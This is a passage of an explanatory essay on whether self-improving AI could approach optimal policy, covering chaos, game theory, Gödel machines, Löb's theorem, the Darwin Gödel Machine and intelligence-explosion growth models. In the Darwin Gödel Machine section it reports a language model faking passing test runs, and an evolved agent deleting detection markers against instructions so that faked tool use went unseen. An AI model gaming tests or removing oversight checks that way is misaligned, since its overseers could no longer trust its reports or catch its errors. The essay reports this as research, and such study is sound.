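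This rules out making a list, but somebody could still find a shortcut. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles. Charles Bouton published a rule in 1901 that finds a winning move by simple arithmetic on the pile sizes, and it works even when the piles allow far more positions than Go. Robson's theorem rules out a fast rule that covers Go boards of every size, but one might still exist for the standard board. A weak solution could also skip most positions. The checkers solution relied on a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

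### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error δ becomes useless when the error reaches some larger size Δ, after

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ) days.

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5 °C that doubles every two days, and people stop finding it useful at 8 °C. The error has to double four times, so the forecast lasts eight days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings and extend the forecast to about 28 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more days. If the precision comes from averaging independent readings, each thousandfold improvement takes a million times as many readings.

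The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Measuring smaller and smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less, and there may be a finite limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, even with almost perfect measurements. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested this with high-resolution simulations in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at about ten days, and found that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would add up to five more.

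A system that can't predict the weather on a given day next year can still know the odds, for example that July will probably be warmer than January. A farmer can use those odds to choose the best crop. So chaos need not prevent a system from finding the best policy, but it limits how well that policy can do, because even the crop with the best odds will be the wrong one in some years.

### Facts that only experiments supply

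If a lock has 10,000 equally likely codes and reveals only whether each attempt is right, the best policy is to try the codes in any order without repeats, which takes about 5,000 attempts on average. A superintelligence restricted to entering codes couldn't improve on this policy, even though it's simple enough for a child to know.

If the lock instead answered any yes-or-no question about the code, 14 questions would be enough, because 14 answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities. Intelligence helps a great deal when an agent can choose its questions, but it can't reduce the number of questions below the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities unless some possibilities start out more likely than others.

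Medicine has both kinds of difficulty. Suppose a drug may cut the five-year death rate from 10% to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need to follow about 13,500 patients in each of two groups for five years. A system that understood the disease better might find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, which would shorten later trials. But the first check of that sign would still depend on waiting to see which patients survived. Better use of existing records could also replace some experiments, though only where the records already contain the answer.

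Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence need not be omnipotent. They don't take it as certain that such a system could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will, even if progress continues far beyond the human level.

### Opponents who are just as capable

Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna could predict Ben nine times in ten, she would win 90% of the rounds, but they can't both predict each other that well. The best either can guarantee is half the rounds, by tossing the coin. The game has been solved exactly, and a player with unlimited intelligence still wins only half the time against someone who tosses.

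Theorists have a more general version of this difficulty. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, studies players who meet repeatedly. Each player starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, then updates them after every round. The paper proves that such players come to predict each other and play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to what the other will really do.

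The condition is hard to meet when both players are sophisticated. Suppose Anna's list holds every strategy that a program can run in an hour. Finding her best reply to the whole list may take more than an hour, in which case her own strategy isn't on it. If Ben reasons the same way from the same list, neither player's list contains the other's real strategy. Extending the limit to two hours doesn't solve the problem, because finding the best reply then takes longer too. AIXI's inability to represent another AIXI is an extreme form of the same problem.

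Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), using the reflective oracles of the last section. Suppose a program asks the oracle what the program itself will do and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. Because this avoids the paradox, there is a list that includes every computable strategy and also the best replies of players who reason about that list. An agent can still get stuck if its starting probabilities are bad, so the three researchers used Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The researchers proved that these agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, even in a world whose rules the agents didn't know.

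For Anna and Ben, however, reaching the equilibrium means that each wins half the rounds. The solution to the grain-of-truth problem shows that equally capable agents can understand one another, but it doesn't give any of them an advantage.

### Outplaying people without solving the game

None of this protects people much, because a system can outplay them without solving the game, as Chinook did at checkers. Chess is solved only for positions with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching six to eight moves ahead, and occasionally twenty, with a hand-tuned scoring formula of 8,000 terms. AlphaGo, which beat a top professional at Go in 2016, started from 30 million examples of expert play and then improved by playing against itself.

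Games at odds, in which the engine starts with a handicap, help show how large the gap is. In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won the match 5½ to 2½. In 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, with a different handicap in each. It drew the two games it started a pawn down and a third in which it started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. It won the fourth, in which Nakamura had several free moves at the start.

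In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight, a piece worth about three pawns. The developers of Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions of their engine to play with a material handicap, and these have beaten grandmasters from a knight down in fast games. Part of the improvement comes from modelling the opponent better. An engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between losing lines, while the new versions steer towards positions that people tend to misplay. A system may therefore gain more from modelling human weaknesses than from getting closer to perfect play.

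But skill can't make up for every disadvantage. A perfect player with only a king left will lose to any competent club player who still has a queen, because the position is so simple that the club player won't make a serious mistake for the perfect player to exploit. Time also matters, since people blunder more when they have to move fast. The results of games in which an engine gives odds are therefore evidence that much greater skill can offset a moderate disadvantage in a complicated contest. They don't show how much intelligence it would take to offset a given disadvantage in money, weapons or legal authority, and in chess the engine also starts with full knowledge of the rules.

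In an unsolved game, a weaker player may still find a way to beat a stronger one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to misjudge a large ring of stones, but lost to amateurs at ordinary Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help during play. An exact solution to Go would not have had this weakness. People facing a dominant but imperfect system might find a flaw in the same way if, like the researchers, they could study the system and survive their failed attempts.

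### Do limits on prediction restrict capability in practice?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty about the future places a fundamental limit on intelligence. Past a certain horizon, more computing power doesn't improve a forecast, because small errors have grown too large. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that the limits are real but denies that they restrict AI very much. The existence of a limit doesn't show that people are anywhere near it.

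Sotala's main evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a missile test or the fall of a president. The best of them, the "superforecasters", were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional analysts with access to secret information. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and at least some spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Much of their advantage came from breaking a question into parts and considering many ways an event might come about.

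Sotala adds that people can usually follow only about three causes through six steps when they imagine how events will unfold. A machine could follow thousands and pursue several lines of enquiry at once. Better theories can also make a field more predictable, as meteorology did for the weather. Even if nobody can foresee a rare shock, a good forecaster may be able to predict its effects.

The tournament counts against Lawrence's argument as applied to people, since ordinary forecasters had not reached the limit of what public information allowed. It is much weaker evidence about how far a machine could go, because the questions had definite answers and the longest horizon in the comparison was less than a year. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded from an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, that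 long-range political forecasting is "simply impossible".

Weather forecasting is a harder test, because decades of records exist and the physics is well understood. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015), Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found that the range of useful forecasts had grown by about one day per decade, while computing power grew enormously. That is much closer to Lawrence's picture. A superintelligence using today's instruments might add a few days, but it could not predict rain on a particular day next summer.

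Sotala's conclusion is more plausible once we consider how little prediction an agent needs when it can correct its actions often. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a fingertip would fall if left alone for a minute, but people can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. In the temperature example, an agent that measured again every day would never work with an error above about 0.7 °C, even though its eight-day forecasts were worthless. Driving, running a company and most conflicts also allow frequent correction. In all of these, a system can win by reacting faster or predicting slightly further ahead than its rivals, who face the same uncertainty.

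The limits matter far more for irreversible decisions whose results appear only decades later. Such decisions may also be harder to learn to make well. In Sotala's own account, skill depends on practice with quick, clear feedback, which is why chess masters become reliable and many intelligence analysts do not. A system could therefore become extremely good at outmanoeuvring people from week to week while knowing little more than they do about how its choices would turn out in fifty years.

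## How can a system improve itself and know that it has?

A system that changes itself needs a way to judge each change. Step 3 of the claim, in which a system comes closer and closer to the best policy, assumes that it can do this reliably many times in a row. The two main methods computer scientists have tried are to prove in advance that a change will help, or to make the change and test the result.

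### What a system can change

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on introspection supplied the weak and strong senses of RSI, sort self-improving systems by the layer they modify. A system built on a language model can edit its prompt, its stored memories and skills, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and controls when it runs. In principle, it could also produce new training data, a new model architecture or new chips.

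Most changes a system makes to itself improve one component without making the system better at making further changes. A chess program that rewrites its opening book plays better chess but is no better at writing chess programs. A program that writes code is different because it is made of code. If it builds itself a better tool for editing files, it can use that tool the next time it edits itself.

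It is harder to check whether a change made a system better at improving itself than whether it made the system better at a task. A few hundred games will show whether a new opening book helps a game-playing program. To learn whether a new editing tool made a system better at improving itself, someone has to let the old and new versions both improve themselves for several rounds and then compare the resulting systems.

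### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the world in some ordinary, imperfect way, and the other searches for proofs. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code (including the searcher itself), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which gives the value of the machine's expected future, for example its total reward over its lifetime.

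The searcher keeps generating pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof about it. It can extend a proof only by fixed rules, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording a fact about the machine's current state. It succeeds when a proof ends in a "target theorem" of this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t)

Here u is expected utility. Finding and checking a proof takes time, so the machine first makes sure that time t has not passed. It then hands control to the new program, which may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

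Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to the computing it does and it gets none while building, it trades 100 years at the old speed for 90 years at the new one. The target theorem then holds if the new hardware is more than about 1.11 times as fast as the old.

If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for something better. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for any rewrite the searcher might find later, and Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal". The result assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. It also holds only relative to those axioms, so a machine whose axioms described the world wrongly could prove that a ruinous change was an improvement.

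### Why such proofs are rarely available

Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, along with any whose proofs are too long for it to find. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement.

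Those results concern the hardest cases. Other cases are easy, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible drawbacks. In practice, the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to state the relevant facts about a large neural network as axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a new testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and which tasks the agent is given, and the same tool may confuse a different agent.

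Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people improve software all the time without proofs, by trying it out. Schmidhuber's programs from the 1990s worked this way. They modified themselves, and the success-story algorithm later undid any changes that had not led to faster reward. He regards this method as much weaker in theory, though it did solve a complex task.

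### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that requires proof faces a further difficulty when it builds a successor that will also rely on proofs, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system F can prove the statement "if F proves X, then X is true". Löb's theorem says that F can then prove X itself. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, this means a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement.

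The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if F proves S, then X". Suppose F proves S. F can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it has proved S, and the two together give a proof of X. F can carry out this argument itself, and it also proves that if F proves X, then X is true. F therefore proves that if F proves S, then X. This is equivalent to S, so F proves S, and therefore X.

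Suppose an agent takes an action only if the formal system F proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, since it is building the successor to delegate that work. Instead, it needs to prove in F that any action F proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. If F could prove that statement for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

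Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 for a chain of agents, each of which must approve the next. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their chain and calls the problem by its usual name, the "Löbian obstacle". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same obstacle when a machine considers rewriting its own source code, because the machine can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

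One way around this problem is for each agent to use a weaker proof system than the one before. An agent that uses F plus an axiom that F is sound can trust a successor that uses F, but that successor can only trust one that uses a still weaker system. If the designers add 50 such axioms, each stating that the system built so far is sound, the chain can run for 50 generations before it is back to F. *Paradoxes of rational agency* instead limits the successor to thinking, so that the first agent still decides how to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some of its code can't be changed, and so can't be improved.

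The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program X that accepts a successor Y if the axioms of arithmetic prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. This lets X accept an exact copy of itself. Handing over control isn't a loss, so X can't lose on its first step, and therefore neither can Y. X then can't lose within two steps, and repeating the argument shows that it never loses. The argument works for an observer who believes the axioms are sound, but X can't prove that they are.

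Other researchers change the form of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two replacements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system could trust itself if it made revisable estimates, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a system. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so a system can't avoid the problem just by having too little memory or time to search for every proof.

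Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for systems that require proof before they act. A company that tests a new AI model and releases it if the results look good doesn't face this obstacle, but it has to decide how far to trust the tests.

### Testing in place of proof: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang, Hu and colleagues keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code, but judges each edit by experiment. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps:

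1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are likelier picks, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200 in all.
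4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. The system had added tools for editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. These features also helped other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

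In the most informative comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. This is evidence that the DGM's agents were becoming better at making improvements as well as at the test. A version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, also did worse, because one bad change made later progress harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. But one run took about two weeks, so these comparisons are slow to repeat.

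A second set of tasks, Polyglot, shows how such a loop can overestimate its own progress. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14% for the first agent to 38% for the best one. On the full benchmark, those agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so the measured gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. A loop that never tested its best agents on new tasks would count that luck as improvement.

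The DGM's language model also cheated, sometimes writing out a fake test run with passing results without running anything. To see whether the system could fix this, the researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2. Their detector relied on special markers that the software recorded whenever the model used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it had faked the tool use. One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify faked tool use. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when the code was visible.

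A search that selects agents by score alone would favor the second agent over the first. The researchers caught the trick by reading the code, which is harder when programs are longer and stranger.

### Later systems

The DGM can't change its language model, its method of choosing parents or its tests. Several successors relax these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, which is closer to the capacity to improve than the agent's own score. Zhang and colleagues report that the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents, in stages meant to keep the target from shifting too fast. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further than the DGM because it can also change the procedure it uses to modify agents, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports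 that it made gains across several domains.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works on programs other than itself. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs when applied repeatedly. Anyone can check this by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it helped speed up the training of the models it relies on, but a 1% saving adds little to the next round.

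The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed outside test, and its progress levels off. In "open-ended" RSI, the system also changes the test or the process that improves it, with nothing outside it held fixed. The DGM is recursive, because each agent builds the next, but it is still measured against a fixed test. Nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers, which date from 2024 to 2026, study the bounded kind. However, the survey doesn't cover unpublished work at AI companies, and one person made all the classifications.

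### Training on one's own output

A system could also try to improve by training on text it has written. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions some rare fact. A model that has learned this frequency writes 100 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact. Otherwise, its frequency drifts randomly from one generation to the next until every text mentions it or none does. Since the expected frequency stays at 1% throughout, the fact has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

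Researchers call this loss of variety "model collapse". Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that it results from learning on finite samples, whatever the model's architecture, and that the model's estimate of the truth also drifts when nothing outside corrects it. He assumes that the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. In the example, the fact could return if some of the original texts were kept in every round.

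An outside check can also make self-training productive. If a model solves a type of problem one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct solution. A perfect checker picks out the correct solutions, and the next model trains on those. Although the model wrote all the solutions, the information about which ones were right came from the checker. This method suits mathematics and programming because proof checkers and test suites can check the answers.

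A slightly unreliable checker does more damage as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. When the model is right 10% of the time, about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. When it is right 1% of the time, about 83% are wrong. A checker that was good enough for earlier rounds can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on the problems the system most needs to learn from.

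Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the checks are more reliable. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse.

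Experiments are another source of outside information. A system that proposes drugs or chip designs can learn from laboratory results even if no program can score its ideas, though it still has to decide which questions are worth an experiment.

### Would its objective survive?

An agent that judges every change by its current objective has a reason to keep that objective. Suppose a railway control system is designed only to maximize punctuality and predicts that 95% of trains will be on time. It considers a rewrite that would make it minimize fuel use instead, after which 80% would be on time. The system rejects the rewrite because it would reduce punctuality. The Gödel machine likewise can replace its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. This protects the objective the designers wrote, including any mistakes in it.

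A system may want to change its decision rule even while keeping its objective. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. Yet once the coin has landed on heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that looks only at the consequences from that point on will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite its decision rule so that it would pay.

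*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that follow "updateless" decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, so they pay the $10. The paper proves that these agents never strictly prefer an action that modifies themselves. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this result because the agents reason with probabilities instead of requiring proof.

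The strongest version of the result needs several assumptions. An agent's rewards must depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger other modifications. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. They call even the results they hope to prove next "woefully unrealistic". The theorem also does not determine what an agent does when it is indifferent to a change.

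A system that tries to preserve its objective may not be able to. A Gödel machine can read its objective in its own code, but nobody can yet reliably read one from the weights of a large neural network. When such a network trains a successor, the objective may change as a side effect, and tests cover only some of the situations where the change would matter. If each generation independently had a 99% chance of passing the objective on intact, and nothing corrected the failures, the chance that it survived would fall to half after 69 generations.

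In a loop like the DGM, the test decides which agents have descendants, so the agents' own objectives need not affect the outcome. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behavior in their agents but warn that if a test leaves out something people care about, such as safety, the loop could make the error worse with each generation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that there is no deep difference between keeping one's own goals stable and building a successor that shares them. If so, an AI system that cared about its objective but could not verify that a successor shared it would face the same problem people face with AI, and would have a reason not to build the successor. That reason would not apply to a process that selects systems only by their test scores.

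## How fast could the loop run, and where would it stop?

Step 3 of the claim supposes that a self-improving system keeps getting better until little separates it from the best policy. Whether it would, and how quickly, depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists and computer scientists usually study this with a growth equation:

dA/dt = k · Aʳ

A is the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent r measures the feedback. Doubling A doubles dA/dt if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is smaller, and more than doubles it if r is larger.

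Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1, A doubles every 0.69 years. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With r = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years, which is called a finite-time singularity. If A starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(r − 1)) years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a bound for a wider class of equations, and this formula is a special case of it. Small differences in r change the date greatly, from ten years if r is 1.1 to a hundred if r is 1.01.

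After one year the three systems are at 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and someone with noisy measurements could easily confuse them. Ord also doubts that anyone working with these equations expects capability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation might describe part of the rise, until something it leaves out becomes more important.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that most of this work builds on:

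dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first, so if the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. Farming, drug development and computer hardware fit this pattern, since steady progress in each has taken more and more research labor.

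AI changes the model because A can now feed into L. Let A stand for efficiency, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and suppose that they do all the research. Then L = C · A, where C is the computing power that runs them, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this is the first equation again with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. The growth rate ends up about 15% higher, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.8, the growth rate would fall by about 13% with each doubling, and r would be 0.8.

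*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio λ/β. This ratio passes 1 exactly when r does, but the two otherwise differ (in the first example, the ratio is 1.5 and r is 1.2). The central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

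Growth could also accelerate before AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the point at which AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. By its rough calculation, this would require each extra point on a standard index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and the actual figure has been about 9%, though it is rising.

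In these models, a rise in A means that the same computing power can run more copies of a researcher, though the copies need not be any smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately. In its model, better technology lets the same computing power do more and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most important constraint.

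### Why generation time matters

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, though only a narrow family of continuous equations behaves this way. Ord's example is dA/dt = A · log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. Growth like this could occur if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because each learned a little from the others' work.

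But self-improvement happens in discrete turns, because one system has to finish helping to build the next before the next can do any work. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

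A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Turns of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, but turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit. The total gain in capability also has to grow without limit, which it would even if each turn added only the same small amount.

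Suppose the first turn takes 12 months and each later turn takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many turns would then take 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months in total. The system would complete six turns in the first five years, roughly tripling its capability if each turn raises it by 20%, and infinitely many in the next five.

If no turn can take less than a month, the first 24 turns are unaffected and take about 110 months. The next would have taken slightly less than a month, so from then on each turn takes exactly one month. By month 120 the system has completed 33 turns, and its capability is about 410 times the starting level instead of infinite. This minimum removes the singularity, but once it applies, capability multiplies by almost nine every year, compared with a gain of 20% in the first year.

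The shortest realistic time for one cycle of the loop depends on which part of the system is changing. A program can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds. Designing and training a better model takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones don't advance. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run for a leading model can take three months or more, which would allow at most four such models a year if they were trained one after another.

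Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name two main obstacles to such an explosion, training time and a fixed supply of computing power, and argue that both have plausible workarounds. To reduce the delay from training, developers can make it more efficient or keep improving a model after its main training run. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of training can finish in half the time or train a stronger model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

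Growth rates alone could not confirm that a singularity was coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, because growth rates don't show how much shorter the generations can get.

### Measures that go to infinity

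Some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between failures. Like Hutter's rescaled chess score, this average becomes infinite when the system performs perfectly, even though the share of tasks done correctly has only risen to 100%. The system has solved one narrow problem and may be no better at anything else.

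This affects the "time horizon", a widely used measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes half the time. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test. The system could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

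The choice of scale is less of a problem when neither scale has a maximum. Chess ratings are a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress can look steady in ratings and exponential in strength. But if strength went to infinity by some date, the ratings would too. The choice is a bigger problem when only one scale has a maximum, or when one covers far fewer abilities than the other.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the second case. The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, and many of these involve code, where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. Those abilities might accelerate while others, such as judgment in business or medicine, improved much more slowly. AI research would then be close to effectively solved while most other problems were not.

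### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

In a software-only explosion, AI systems improve their own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas and tests use computing power, so millions of AI systems doing research might end up waiting for the same machines.

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

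Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labor, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1, the formula works as if researchers now spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even instant thought would then only double the pace. For any negative ρ, faster thought can multiply the pace by at most 2^(−1/ρ).

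| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

The research organization Epoch AI cites an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. Davidson says that economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but gives several reasons for expecting a value closer to zero in AI. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, better algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments.

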